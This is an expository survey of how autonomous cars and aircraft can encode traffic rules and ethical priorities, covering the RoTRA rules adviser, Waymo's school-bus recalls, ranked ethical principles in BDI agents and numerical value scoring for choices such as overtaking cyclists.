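*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) puts the traffic rules in the Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA), a program that runs in the car but is separate from the agent. The car sends RoTRA a description of its situation, RoTRA returns the actions that the rules require or recommend, and the car decides what to do. This separation lets a regulator read the rules and test whether a car follows them without seeing the manufacturer's source code. RoTRA can also advise a car that has no BDI agent, provided the car can state its beliefs and intentions in RoTRA's vocabulary.

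A situation has three parts, ⟨Context, Beliefs, Intentions⟩. The context is either "standard" or "emergency", since most of the Highway Code doesn't apply in an emergency and a few rules apply only then. Each rule lists the situation it covers and a set of actions, each with the label "must" or "should". A rule *r* applies in a situation *s* when

beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*), intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*) and context(*r*) = context(*s*).

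A rule applies when its context matches the car's and the car has reported every belief and intention the rule mentions, even if it has also reported others. RoTRA gathers the actions from all the rules that apply.

Collenette and colleagues split rule 226 into two facts in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The first covers driving in fog:

```
rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [],
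     [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
```

The second applies once visibility is clear:

```
rule(r226b, standard, [visibilityClear], [],
     [must-fog_lights_off]).
```

The empty brackets mean that neither fact depends on what the car intends. Now suppose the car has driven out of the fog with its fog lights still on. Reduced to the essentials, its query might be:

```
getRecommended(standard, [driving, visibilityClear, fogLightsOn],
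               [], Actions).
```

Rule r226a fails the subset test because the car has not reported seriously reduced visibility, while r226b passes because the car has reported clear visibility. RoTRA returns four actions for this car, all labelled "must". The instruction to switch the fog lights off comes from r226b. The other three are general duties from elsewhere in the Code: to show consideration for others (written `consideration_others`), to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously.

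Even this simple rule changed in translation. Under the Highway Code drivers *may* use fog lights in fog, but in r226a they *should*, because the program labels its actions only "must" or "should". A car that follows every "should" will therefore switch on its fog lights whenever visibility is seriously reduced. The program also omits the figure of 100 metres, so the car's own software has to decide when to report seriously reduced visibility and when to report clear visibility. If it reports neither at 150 metres, neither half of rule 226 applies.

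The team analysed all 307 rules by hand and implemented 313, because some rules needed several Prolog facts, although others are irrelevant to a driverless car, such as rule 94, against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. The team kept rules that repeat one another so that a reader can compare the program with the Code line by line. A RoTRA query with fifteen beliefs, for a car approaching a red light, took about a millisecond on a 2020 desktop computer.

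### The reactive car and the morally bankrupt car

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA in a simulated grid world where each car sees only nearby cells and all cars move at once. Their test cars tried to finish each scenario as quickly as possible. The "reactive" agent followed every action RoTRA recommended, while the "morally bankrupt" agent followed only those labelled "must".

| Scenario | Reactive agent | Morally bankrupt agent |
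|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
| Slow car ahead on a two-lane road | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely and stays in the overtaking lane |
| Right turn across oncoming traffic | Waits for the traffic, then turns | Turns in front of the traffic |

A third agent also asked for advice about the state it expected to be in next, but it behaved just like the reactive one. The team attributes this to the many Highway Code rules that already refer to what a driver intends to do. A car that intends to approach a red light learns before it gets there that it must stop at the line.

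The team would pass the reactive agent in a driving test and fail the morally bankrupt one. The result suggests that a car needs the "should" rules to drive acceptably, and that a regulator could tell whether a car ignores them by watching it drive.

The evidence is thin, though. The team wrote both agents to follow the advice to a set degree, so the experiment mostly shows that the agents behaved as programmed. It covers three scenarios out of the hundreds that the Code implies, and the paper describes what the team observed but gives no counts of violations or near misses. The grid has no skidding or camera errors, and the cars always report their situation truthfully. Collenette and colleagues recognise that real manufacturers might be less honest, and cite Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

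### Duties and conflicts that resist encoding

The morally bankrupt agent's right turn shows a problem with vague duties. Collenette and colleagues describe its driving as strictly legal, but also write that it violated two "must" duties, to show consideration and to drive with care. The agent could ignore these duties because "consideration_others" doesn't correspond to anything it can do. The team suggests that obeying the specific "should" rules can often substitute for consideration. That would work for the right turn, but not for the cyclist on a wet road, where no rule specifies the extra distance.

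Schwammberger and colleagues handle vague traffic law by picking out the clauses that a tester can check objectively. For a left turn, a simulation can record whether the car signalled beforehand and whether it stayed behind a cyclist at the junction. They warn that a car may follow each rule when tested separately and still fail when several apply together.

RoTRA doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict. If a "must" conflicts with a "should", Collenette and colleagues expect the car to follow the "must", and if two "should" rules conflict, it can choose between them. They don't say what the car should do if two "must" rules conflict, though they think there are few enough "must" rules to check for consistency. Alves and Schwammberger give the example of a red light with a green arrow, found in many countries, where one rule requires cars to stop and another lets them turn. To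 find such conflicts, Alves and Schwammberger plan to run the timed automata for different rules side by side in UPPAAL, a model checker. They think the priorities for resolving the conflicts will have to depend on the situation.

The Code implies some priorities. A police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. RoTRA doesn't represent this order explicitly, so if an officer waves a car through a red light, the car could receive one "must" to stop for the light and another to obey the officer, with nothing to show which takes precedence. Programmers could fix this by ranking the rules and discarding the lower-ranked one when two conflict. The car would still have to recognise that the person waving is a police officer.

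An adviser makes it easier to adapt a vehicle for another country, because engineers can replace the rules without changing the agent. Collenette and colleagues count this among RoTRA's main benefits, although they have implemented only the British rules. A new rulebook may also require new beliefs. In Britain, drivers should pass a stationary school bus slowly and carefully. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, all fifty US states require vehicles to stop when a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A car built for Britain doesn't need a belief about stop arms, so to adapt it for the United States, its manufacturer would have to change the perception software as well as the rules.

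### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke the American rule on stopping for school buses in 2025. They stopped or began to stop for a bus, then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and some cars then moved off because the software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo linked twelve citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and changed the software so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped.

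An explicit rule layer would probably have addressed this cause. The cars already had some equivalent of the school bus rule, since they stopped. The fault was in the order of two rules, and the mistaken prediction exposed it. If staying stopped had been a "must" and clearing the way for a bus a "should", an agent that never gives up a "must" for a "should" would have stayed where it was, even if it falsely believed it was in the way. Engineers could also have checked that order before the August release. RoTRA alone would not have guaranteed that the car stayed stopped, because it leaves the decision to the car. The labels would not have helped if the priority vehicle had been an ambulance, because drivers also have a legal duty to let ambulances through.

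A violation in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

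A rule layer would not have prevented that. In RoTRA's terms, the car would not have reported the belief that the bus's signals were active, so the rule would have failed the subset test. A log of the car's beliefs would have helped investigators find the mistaken "No" quickly, but the designers would have had to change how the car forms that belief to keep it stationary, for example by having it ask for a second opinion before accepting a "No" that contradicts its cameras.

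A later Waymo recall involved both kinds of fault. Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

The school bus violations have continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, so correcting the order of the two rules was not enough. The regulator has not yet determined whether the later cases came from wrong priorities, wrong beliefs or something else.

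## Ranking ethical principles to decide when a rule may be broken

When two of RoTRA's "must" rules conflict, the car needs a way to determine which one is worse to break. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe a method for BDI agents in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. Designers rank ethical principles by how bad it is to violate each one, and if every option violates something, the agent picks the option with the least serious violations. They developed the method for uncrewed aircraft, and their worked cases involve flying rather than driving.

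### Principles, policies and plans

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions of an ethical principle and an ethical policy. An *ethical principle*, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false. An *ethical policy* is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad each is to violate, with ties allowed. Their example ranks four principles, starting with the worst to violate: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage self (the aircraft), and do not damage property.

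These principles are abstract, so designers have to specify what would breach them in each context. Moving ten metres to the left could injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each phase of flight therefore has its own list of concrete concerns, ranked so that a higher number means a worse violation.

The same four researchers set out the rule for comparing plans in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. If *n*ₖ(*p*) is the number of concerns of rank *k* that plan *p* violates, the rule amounts to this:

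*p* is more ethical than *q* if, for some rank *i*, *n*ᵢ(*p*) < *n*ᵢ(*q*), and *n*ₖ(*p*) = *n*ₖ(*q*) for every *k* > *i*.

The agent finds the highest rank at which the plans differ and chooses the plan with fewer violations there. If the plans don't differ at any rank, they are equally ethical. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) also orders plans by values sorted into priority levels.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, and the agent has three routes.

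| Route | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Left off the runway | Damaging itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Right off the runway | Damaging itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, even though this violates two concerns and going straight would violate only one. The one is more serious, and no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious violation.

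### When the agent uses the ranking

The designers assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical, because they have verified them against the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of the Highway Code. The agent therefore consults the policy only if it has no applicable plan or has tried one that doesn't seem to be working. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the concerns it risks violating. Dennis and colleagues built this into Ethan, an extension of the Gwendolen language, but used hard-coded stand-ins for the planner.

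Another scenario shows how the ranking can override an ordinary rule. An aircraft approaches head-on, and the Rules of the Air require a right turn. The agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan excludes plans it has already tried for the same goal, so no lawful plan is left. The planner offers three others:

- turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2)
- make an emergency landing, which breaks a low-flying rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and other aircraft (4)
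- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4)

The agent turns left, knowingly breaking the rule. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base rather than making an emergency landing, because landing would involve the same rank 4 violation plus a rank 3 violation.

This differs from an *ethical governor*, a separate component that judges the actions the rest of a system proposes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an early governor, which Ronald Arkin's team designed for autonomous weapons and which vetoed any use of lethal force that broke a prohibition. A veto works when doing nothing is acceptable, but not when an aircraft is running out of fuel and must land somewhere.

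### The emergency landing

Dennis and Fisher illustrate the 2016 work with such a case, in which an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing and has up to four possible sites.

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

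The team used model checking to test the agent's choice for every combination of available sites. With four sites, there are fifteen combinations with at least one site available. They verified, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides, describes two other checks on the aircraft agent. In one, the plans had no names or content, only labels, and the model checker went through all the combinations of violated concerns. This is the most general of the three checks because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right landing sites. The other check varied whether each plan succeeded. The earlier paper did this for the intruder scenario, using properties such as:

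□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ₃, it must also believe that every untried plan violates φ₃ or the more serious φ₄. Verifying each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

According to the 2016 abstract, the agent picks the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs". As with the missed red light, a wrong label from the planner can therefore still lead to a bad landing.

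The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the principles. With only four principles, the power lines and the road tie because both count as damage to property. In the earlier version of the case, choosing either site violates a rank 4 concern about critical infrastructure, but the field with power lines also carries a rank 3 risk of hitting objects on the ground, so the agent chooses the road.

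### A dog in the road

Researchers working on cars have made more use of the idea of ranking than of the Ethan program itself. Marija Slavkovik, who helped develop the aircraft method, also worked on the conflict-based design procedure for cars. In that work, Rakow and colleagues mention a car that must risk either hitting a pet or damaging itself. They expand the example in AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025). A dog runs into a quiet suburban road, and the car can brake straight ahead and injure the dog, steer into the roadside barrier, or swerve into the oncoming lane, where another autonomous car might make room.

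The article does not rank these options, but designers can use the aircraft policy to do so. Braking straight ahead violates the principle on animals, while hitting the barrier violates the principles on self and property. According to the article, swerving into the oncoming lane also risks only material damage, which would tie it with hitting the barrier. That seems to understate the danger, because a head-on collision can injure people in both cars. If the designers count that danger, the car should hit the barrier, with hitting the dog as the second choice and swerving into the oncoming lane as the last.

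The agent would have to start this comparison in time. A car probably has an ordinary plan to brake for obstacles, and Ethan doesn't use the policy while that plan applies. The car would hit the dog before the agent could tell that braking had failed. The designers would need to restrict the braking plan to cases where the agent believes it can stop before the obstacle. With no applicable plan, the agent would use the policy immediately, but it would still have only a fraction of a second to get new plans and compare them.

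### How small a risk counts as a violation

Suppose that hitting the barrier carries a small risk of injuring the passenger. If that risk counts as a violation, hitting the barrier violates the most serious principle, so the car should brake straight ahead and hit the dog. If it doesn't count, the car should still hit the barrier. The ranking can't determine which choice is right, because it depends only on whether a plan violates a principle, not on how likely the violation is.

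Suppose the chance of injuring a person is 1 in 100,000 if the car brakes straight ahead, 1 in 1,000 if it hits the barrier and 1 in 20 if it enters the oncoming lane. Braking is certain to injure the dog, and hitting the barrier is certain to damage the car and the barrier. Entering the oncoming lane has an even chance of damaging both cars. The chance of any other harm is far below 1 in 10,000.

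| A harm counts if its chance is | Brake ahead violates | Barrier violates | Oncoming lane violates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Animals | Self, property | Nothing | Oncoming lane |
| At least 1 in 100 | Animals | Self, property | People, self, property | Barrier |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Animals | People, self, property | People, self, property | Brake ahead |
| Above zero | All four | All four | All four | Three-way tie |

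The policy is the same in every row, but each option ranks first once. In Ethan, the planner decides which labels to attach, so the model checker does not examine this threshold.

Philosophers know this as a problem for any theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how likely a violation must be before it counts, and argues that all the natural answers fail. If any risk counts, the theory becomes absurdly demanding, since almost every action has some chance of violating almost any principle. If only certainties count, the principle almost never applies. A threshold between the two leads to a paradox. Suppose a risk of injury counts only if it is at least 1 in 1,000, and a car makes two swerves that each carry a risk of 0.9 in 1,000. Each swerve is acceptable on its own, but a plan containing both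 has a risk of about 1.8 in 1,000 and violates the principle. A fleet that made 100,000 such swerves would injure about ninety people on average, though no single swerve would count as a violation.

The agent could instead compare the probabilities directly, first minimising the chance of harm to people and considering animals only to break a tie. Here it would brake straight ahead. But two options rarely carry exactly the same risk to people, so the other three principles would almost never matter, and the agent would hit the dog to avoid even a tiny extra risk to its passenger.

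### The case for a ranking and its gaps

Designers who rank principles don't have to decide how much property is worth a life, as they would if they gave each outcome a numerical utility. Dennis and Fisher argued in 2018 that human well-being is hard to capture in a function for a machine to maximise. They also thought that optimising several quantities at once would make the system harder to understand and verify. A regulator can quickly read a list of four principles and object to their order.

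Someone still has to read the ranked list for mistakes. The code printed for the brake-failure scenario reverses the four ranks given in the paper's text, putting damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. Under the paper's rule, an agent with those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, since the paper reports that the agent turns left. The mistake is easy to spot because the list is short, but model checking would not catch it if the engineer checked the agent against the same reversed list.

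Justifying the order is a harder problem. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, trace Ethan's ethics to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed a set of basic duties, such as justice and not injuring others, but did not rank them completely. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024), which has its own example of a car that meets a dog, defends its order of principles as matching "legal and ethical intuition". It avoids the problem of risk by stipulating that the passengers will be safe if the car hits a tree. The German ethics code supports putting people first, but it groups animals with property, so it doesn't settle whether the car should wreck itself to spare a dog. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a priority structure that developers can configure, with explanations of how it resolves conflicts.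 That would make an order easier to change, but developers would still have to choose one.

The method also ignores degrees of harm. Dennis and colleagues count a concern as either violated or not, so hitting the barrier at 10 km/h counts the same as hitting it at 50. They also count violated concerns rather than victims, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering five. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) partly addresses this for self-driving cars, though without a BDI agent. It also orders the rules, but gives each one a function that measures how badly the car breaks it, so if a collision with a person is unavoidable, the car still tries to reduce its speed as much as possible.

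Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the aircraft method assumes a single foreseen context and only one possible plan. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since the method exists to choose between several. The objection about context is fair, and Dennis and colleagues openly make this assumption. An aircraft is in one phase of flight at a time, but a car can be near a school and in roadworks at once. If the two contexts have different concerns at the same rank, the agent may be unable to determine which is worse. For unfamiliar contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a local software agent could tell the vehicle what would breach each principle there.

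Dennis and Fisher write that, without an agreed philosophy of morality, systems that rank ethical principles can probably do no better than choose the right outcome most of the time. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how far principles need labels for severity and uncertainty. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) cites later work by Simon Kolker and colleagues that accounts for uncertainty.

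Their design also offers a reply to Huemer's objection that ranking principles leads to absurd demands. Because the ranking is only a fallback, a tiny risk to people does not forbid the car from setting off. This reply is weaker for cars than for aircraft, because cars impose small risks on other people throughout an ordinary journey. A car choosing how much room to give a cyclist is following an ordinary plan, so the agent never consults the ranking.

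## Scoring plans by numerical values

A car that scores its plans numerically can weigh values against one another in ordinary driving, while an agent with ranked principles follows its usual plans there. When the car decides how closely to pass a cyclist, for example, it can accept a small loss in one value for a large gain in another. The designers have to supply the numbers, and small differences between them can change what the car does.

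### An agent that advises the driver

*An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) divides the work between two agents. One contains the traffic rules and drives the car. The other, the ethical agent, monitors the road and the driving agent, and sends the driving agent recommendations. This is a mild form of ethical governor, because the driving agent can accept a recommendation, request another or dismiss it. A human driver can also take over.

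The ethical agent compares plans by their *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Road users are safe | 10 |
| The car's passengers are safe | 10 |
| The car has respected the traffic rules | 9 |
| Minor damage to the car | −1 |
| Minor damage to something nearby, such as a traffic sign | −2 |

Each plan gets one numerical utility, and the agent recommends the plan with the highest utility. The team based these utilities on the German ethics code, which doesn't assign numbers itself.

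If a pedestrian hurries across in front of the car while the light is green, braking scores 10 for keeping the pedestrian safe and driving on scores 9 for respecting the traffic rule. The agent therefore recommends braking. Alves and colleagues count braking here as breaking a rule, although in Britain a green light only allows drivers to proceed if the way is clear.

Now suppose another car is behind. One plan scores 10 for the pedestrian's safety and the other scores 10 for the passengers' safety. Because the scores are tied, the agent warns the human and begins a *handover*, the transfer of control or of a decision from the vehicle to a person or another authority. Whether anyone could take over before the car reached the pedestrian is a separate problem.

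The tie is doubtful because the utilities, like the ranked principles, do not reflect how likely or severe a harm is. A possible bump from behind therefore counts as much as hitting a pedestrian.

The agent never adds utilities, so only their order matters. Scores of 2 and 1 would have the same effect as 10 and 9. Adding the utilities would be risky with the values used here. In the first example, braking would score 20, for safe road users and safe passengers, and driving on would score 19, for safe passengers and a respected rule. If braking also made the car slide into a traffic sign, the two damage penalties would cut its score to 17, and an agent that added utilities would recommend driving at the pedestrian.

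The 2021 paper presented only a design, which Alves and colleagues planned to build in Gwendolen and check with AJPF. Yamazaki later implemented the design in MASPY, a Python framework for BDI agents, in an undergraduate thesis that Alves supervised, *Implementação de agentes éticos na resolução de conflitos envolvendo veículos autônomos* (2026). The program ran in six simulated junction scenarios, with fixed rules in place of the human.

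Yamazaki's version combines utilities. With a pedestrian ahead and a green light, braking scores 9, which is 10 for the pedestrian's safety minus 1 for wear and discomfort. Swerving scores 6, and driving on scores −1. When there is also a car behind, the program switches to separate formulas, under which braking and driving on both score 10. These formulas omit the 1-point penalty for braking and the 10-point deduction for hitting the pedestrian. Restoring only the braking penalty would put driving on ahead, 10 to 9, while restoring both would put braking ahead, 9 to 0. The tie therefore comes from the programmer's decision to treat the case as a dilemma.

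Another scenario shows a benefit of having two agents. An obstacle blocks the road while another car is alongside. The ethical agent recommends swerving, which scores 6.5 against 6 for braking. The driving agent rejects this because of the car alongside, asks for an alternative and brakes. But the ethical agent had also perceived that car, and it gave swerving the same score as on an empty road.

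### Values that become more urgent with neglect

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) make a value's importance depend on how well the agent has served it so far. Their example is a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. They want it to balance values over time, as a dieter might eat cake on a birthday but walk to the shop to buy it.

The method starts with a *goal-plan tree*. Each goal branches into plans, any one of which could achieve it, and each plan branches into sub-goals, all of which the agent must achieve. The designer labels plans with their effects on values. For example, preparing toast changes wealth by −1 and sustainability by +20, and eating it changes health by −10. The agent adds up the effects of a whole course of action. If an effect depends on something unknown, the agent uses the average. Walking to the local pizza shop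 adds 4 to health but is possible only in good weather, so if the chance of that is 50%, it counts as 2.

The current importance of a value *v* is

CI(*v*) = sal(*v*, *g*) × *f*(T(*v*) − S(*v*))

Here *g* is the agent's goal, and sal(*v*, *g*) is the *salience* of the value *v*, or how much it matters for that goal. T(*v*) is the target level for the value, and S(*v*) is its *value state*, the level at which the agent currently satisfies it. The value state falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The function *f* turns the gap between target and state into a measure of urgency, and the designer can choose the shape of *f*.

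To select a course of action, the agent minimises

Σ sal(*v*, *g*) × (max{T(*v*) − S(*v*), 0})²

where Σ means adding up over all the values. Squaring makes large gaps count disproportionately, and a value at or above its target adds nothing. S(*v*) must here mean the state after the plan has had its effects, since otherwise every plan would have the same total. An external solver finds the minimum, so the BDI language needs no changes. The meal problem took about 0.23 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about three metres.

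One of the paper's results doesn't match this formula. In the example, the four values are equally salient and each has a target of 100. Their states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is pizza from the local shop, but under the printed formula the pizza scores 9,521 and a frozen meal scores 6,554, and lower scores are better. The program may differ from the formula, or the example may contain a mistake. The mismatch is harder to spot than the reversed ranks in the aircraft paper because readers have to redo the sum.

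### Overtaking a cyclist

The following car example simplifies the method. It sets *f*(*x*) = *x*, multiplies each value's current importance by the change a plan would cause in that value, and adds the results to score the plan. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score.

| | Salience | Target | State | Effect of close overtake | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | +5 | −3 |
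| Cyclist comfort | 0.6 | 10 | 9 | −8 | +2 |

The importance of punctuality is 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8, and that of comfort is 0.6 × (10 − 9) = 0.6. The scores are:

- close overtake: 4.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 8 = 19.2
- waiting: −4.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = −13.2

The car overtakes. If the state of comfort is 2 instead of 9, its importance rises to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and the scores become:

- close overtake: 4.8 × 5 − 4.8 × 8 = −14.4
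- waiting: −4.8 × 3 + 4.8 × 2 = −4.8

Now the car waits. Cranefield and colleagues' own formula, under which the plan with the lower score is chosen, leads to the same choices. In the first case, overtaking scores 49.4 and waiting scores 64.8. In the second, overtaking scores 154.4 and waiting scores 86.4.

The road, the cyclist and the manoeuvre are the same in both cases. The car passes closely in the first because it has treated cyclists well so far, which makes their comfort less urgent. This kind of balancing suits a diet, where the person who eats the cake also does the walking. On the road, the passenger benefits from the close pass, and the cyclist it frightens is probably not the one the car gave plenty of room ten minutes ago. Cranefield and colleagues also assume that opposed values can't both be important at once, which would rule out cases where the passenger is late and the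 cyclist ahead is nervous.

Safety therefore needs a hard limit outside the sum. In a BDI program, the plan's condition can set that limit, as the required gap did for the earlier overtaking plan. Cranefield and colleagues' solver already excludes plans whose conditions don't hold, so it would never score a pass with a smaller gap.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use such a limit in the software that plans a car's path, without a BDI agent. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. It sets aside any path above a *maximum acceptable risk*, then compares the rest by a weighted sum of risk, comfort and progress. In their example, overtaking some cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind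 them, however much time overtaking would save. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares them by risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights for its ethical principles. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than with a planner that protected only its own car, while the risk to the car was similar. But the simulated road users didn't react to the car, and there were few accidents to compare. The limit also has the same threshold problem as ranked principles. The team doesn't propose values for the limit or the weights, which they think should come from a social consensus.

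### Where the numbers come from

Designers usually set the numbers by hand. In Yamazaki's obstacle scenario, the car swerves rather than brakes because one multiplier is 0.75 and the other is 0.70. If both were 0.70, the scores would tie and the car would call for a human. Yamazaki acknowledges that the numbers in a real system would need to be calibrated through experiments with human operators.

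Researchers can also ask people how much each value matters to them. For *ValuePilot* (2025), 40 people rated the importance of six values in their daily lives from 0 to 1, then ranked possible actions in household scenarios. The researchers could then test whether a program given a person's ratings would make similar choices. A car would need ratings from other road users, such as cyclists, as well as from its owner, and someone must decide how much each person's ratings count.

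More recent systems use a language model for part of this work. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model turns a user's request into whole-number weights from 0 to 10 for the car's planner. Its instructions require it to explain the changes in simple terms, without mentioning weights. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) has a language model compare the estimated value gains of several plans and select one. These methods save the designer some work, but the first has the same drawback as letting owners set the distance for passing cyclists.

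Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, show how much the choice of plan depends on the weights. They adapted a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The program scores four options from the viewpoints of a policymaker who cares about the law, a driver who cares about time and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest, partly because the researchers assumed that cyclists dislike having a car behind them for long. A small change in the weights can change which option scores highest.

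The formulas behind each viewpoint matter as much as the weights. When the car is one metre over the line, the policymaker's score is 0.82 out of 1. When the car has been following for ten seconds longer than the driver's patience allows, the driver's score is 0.14. Even with equal weights, the model therefore scores a short delay far lower than a clear breach of the law. Suryana and colleagues recognise that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing. They also multiply each score by a factor that penalises lopsided weights, but the factor is the same for all four options, so it can't change which one wins for a given set of weights.

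The choice of *f* has a similar effect in the overtaking example. In the simplified version, the car starts waiting when the state of comfort falls below 3.6, but with Cranefield and colleagues' squared gaps it starts waiting below about 7.7. At a state of 6, the car therefore waits only if the gaps are squared, even though the saliences, targets and effects are the same in both versions.

To help manage this sensitivity, Suryana and colleagues map which option wins under each combination of weights, though they don't say which weights are right. Designers can use the map to see how close their own combination is to a boundary where a different option would win. They suggest that a regulator could also work backwards from a car's choice to the weights that would produce it, without seeing the manufacturer's code. This would help expose a car that puts its passengers' time far above everything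 else.

### Values without a common scale

A more basic objection is that some values can't be put on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some philosophers call values incommensurable when people can rank them but can't measure how much better one is, while others reserve the word for values that people can't rank. Alves and colleagues' agent needs only a ranking because it never adds utilities, but Cranefield and colleagues' agent needs amounts because its total depends on how many points of punctuality make up for a point of comfort.

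*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because any utility function must impose arbitrary weights, contradict itself across contexts or leave values out. The paper also considers keeping the whole Pareto frontier, which excludes an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. It calls this a real improvement. But this wouldn't help much behind the cyclist, because overtaking is better for punctuality and waiting is better for comfort, so both options remain.

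A car's designers can answer that they don't need a complete theory of human values, only acceptable choices among a few plans. That answer is reasonable when a hard limit has already removed the dangerous plans. It is less convincing in the case of the pedestrian with a car behind, where the agent is supposed to recognise that the choice is too hard for it.

Alves and colleagues' agent recognises hard choices by looking for equal scores. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains why incommensurable options aren't equal. If two options were equally good, slightly improving one would make it the better choice, but in a hard choice it doesn't. Suppose driving on would also save the passengers a minute, and the designers raised its score from 10 to 10.1. The agent would then recommend driving on, although the choice would be just as hard. Requiring a clear lead is safer. In school zones,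 Yamazaki's program requires a lead of 4 points, so it refers a choice between 9 and 6 to the human. But even scores that are far apart may measure things that have no common scale.

Other BDI researchers avoid scoring plans with numbers. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, point out that people's preferences are hard to turn into utilities, and that numbers can't directly represent options people leave unranked. Their method lets designers state conditional preferences, such as driving to nearby places but flying to distant ones, and converts these into an ordering of plans before the agent runs. A car's designers could write "on a wet road, prefer waiting to overtaking" without assigning a numerical value to each minute of delay.

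Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, rank the values themselves and treat each plan's effects as arguments for or against it. In their example, a robot fetching medicine ranks safety above its own good condition, and both above a neighbour's privacy. It can cut through the neighbour's garden, cross the road away from the crossing or step through water. It should step through the water, because the argument from safety defeats the argument from its own condition. The method still assumes that the agent can compare any two values. Conditional preferences don't require this, but a car behind a cyclist must either overtake or wait, even if its designers haven't ranked those options.

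## Setting the limits within which the car may settle a value conflict

Designers who can't rank every pair of values can still decide in advance which conflicts the car may settle by itself. Rakow and colleagues want designers to write these limits as conditions. The car makes its own trade-offs while the conditions hold, and otherwise passes the decision to a driver, a remote operator or another program.

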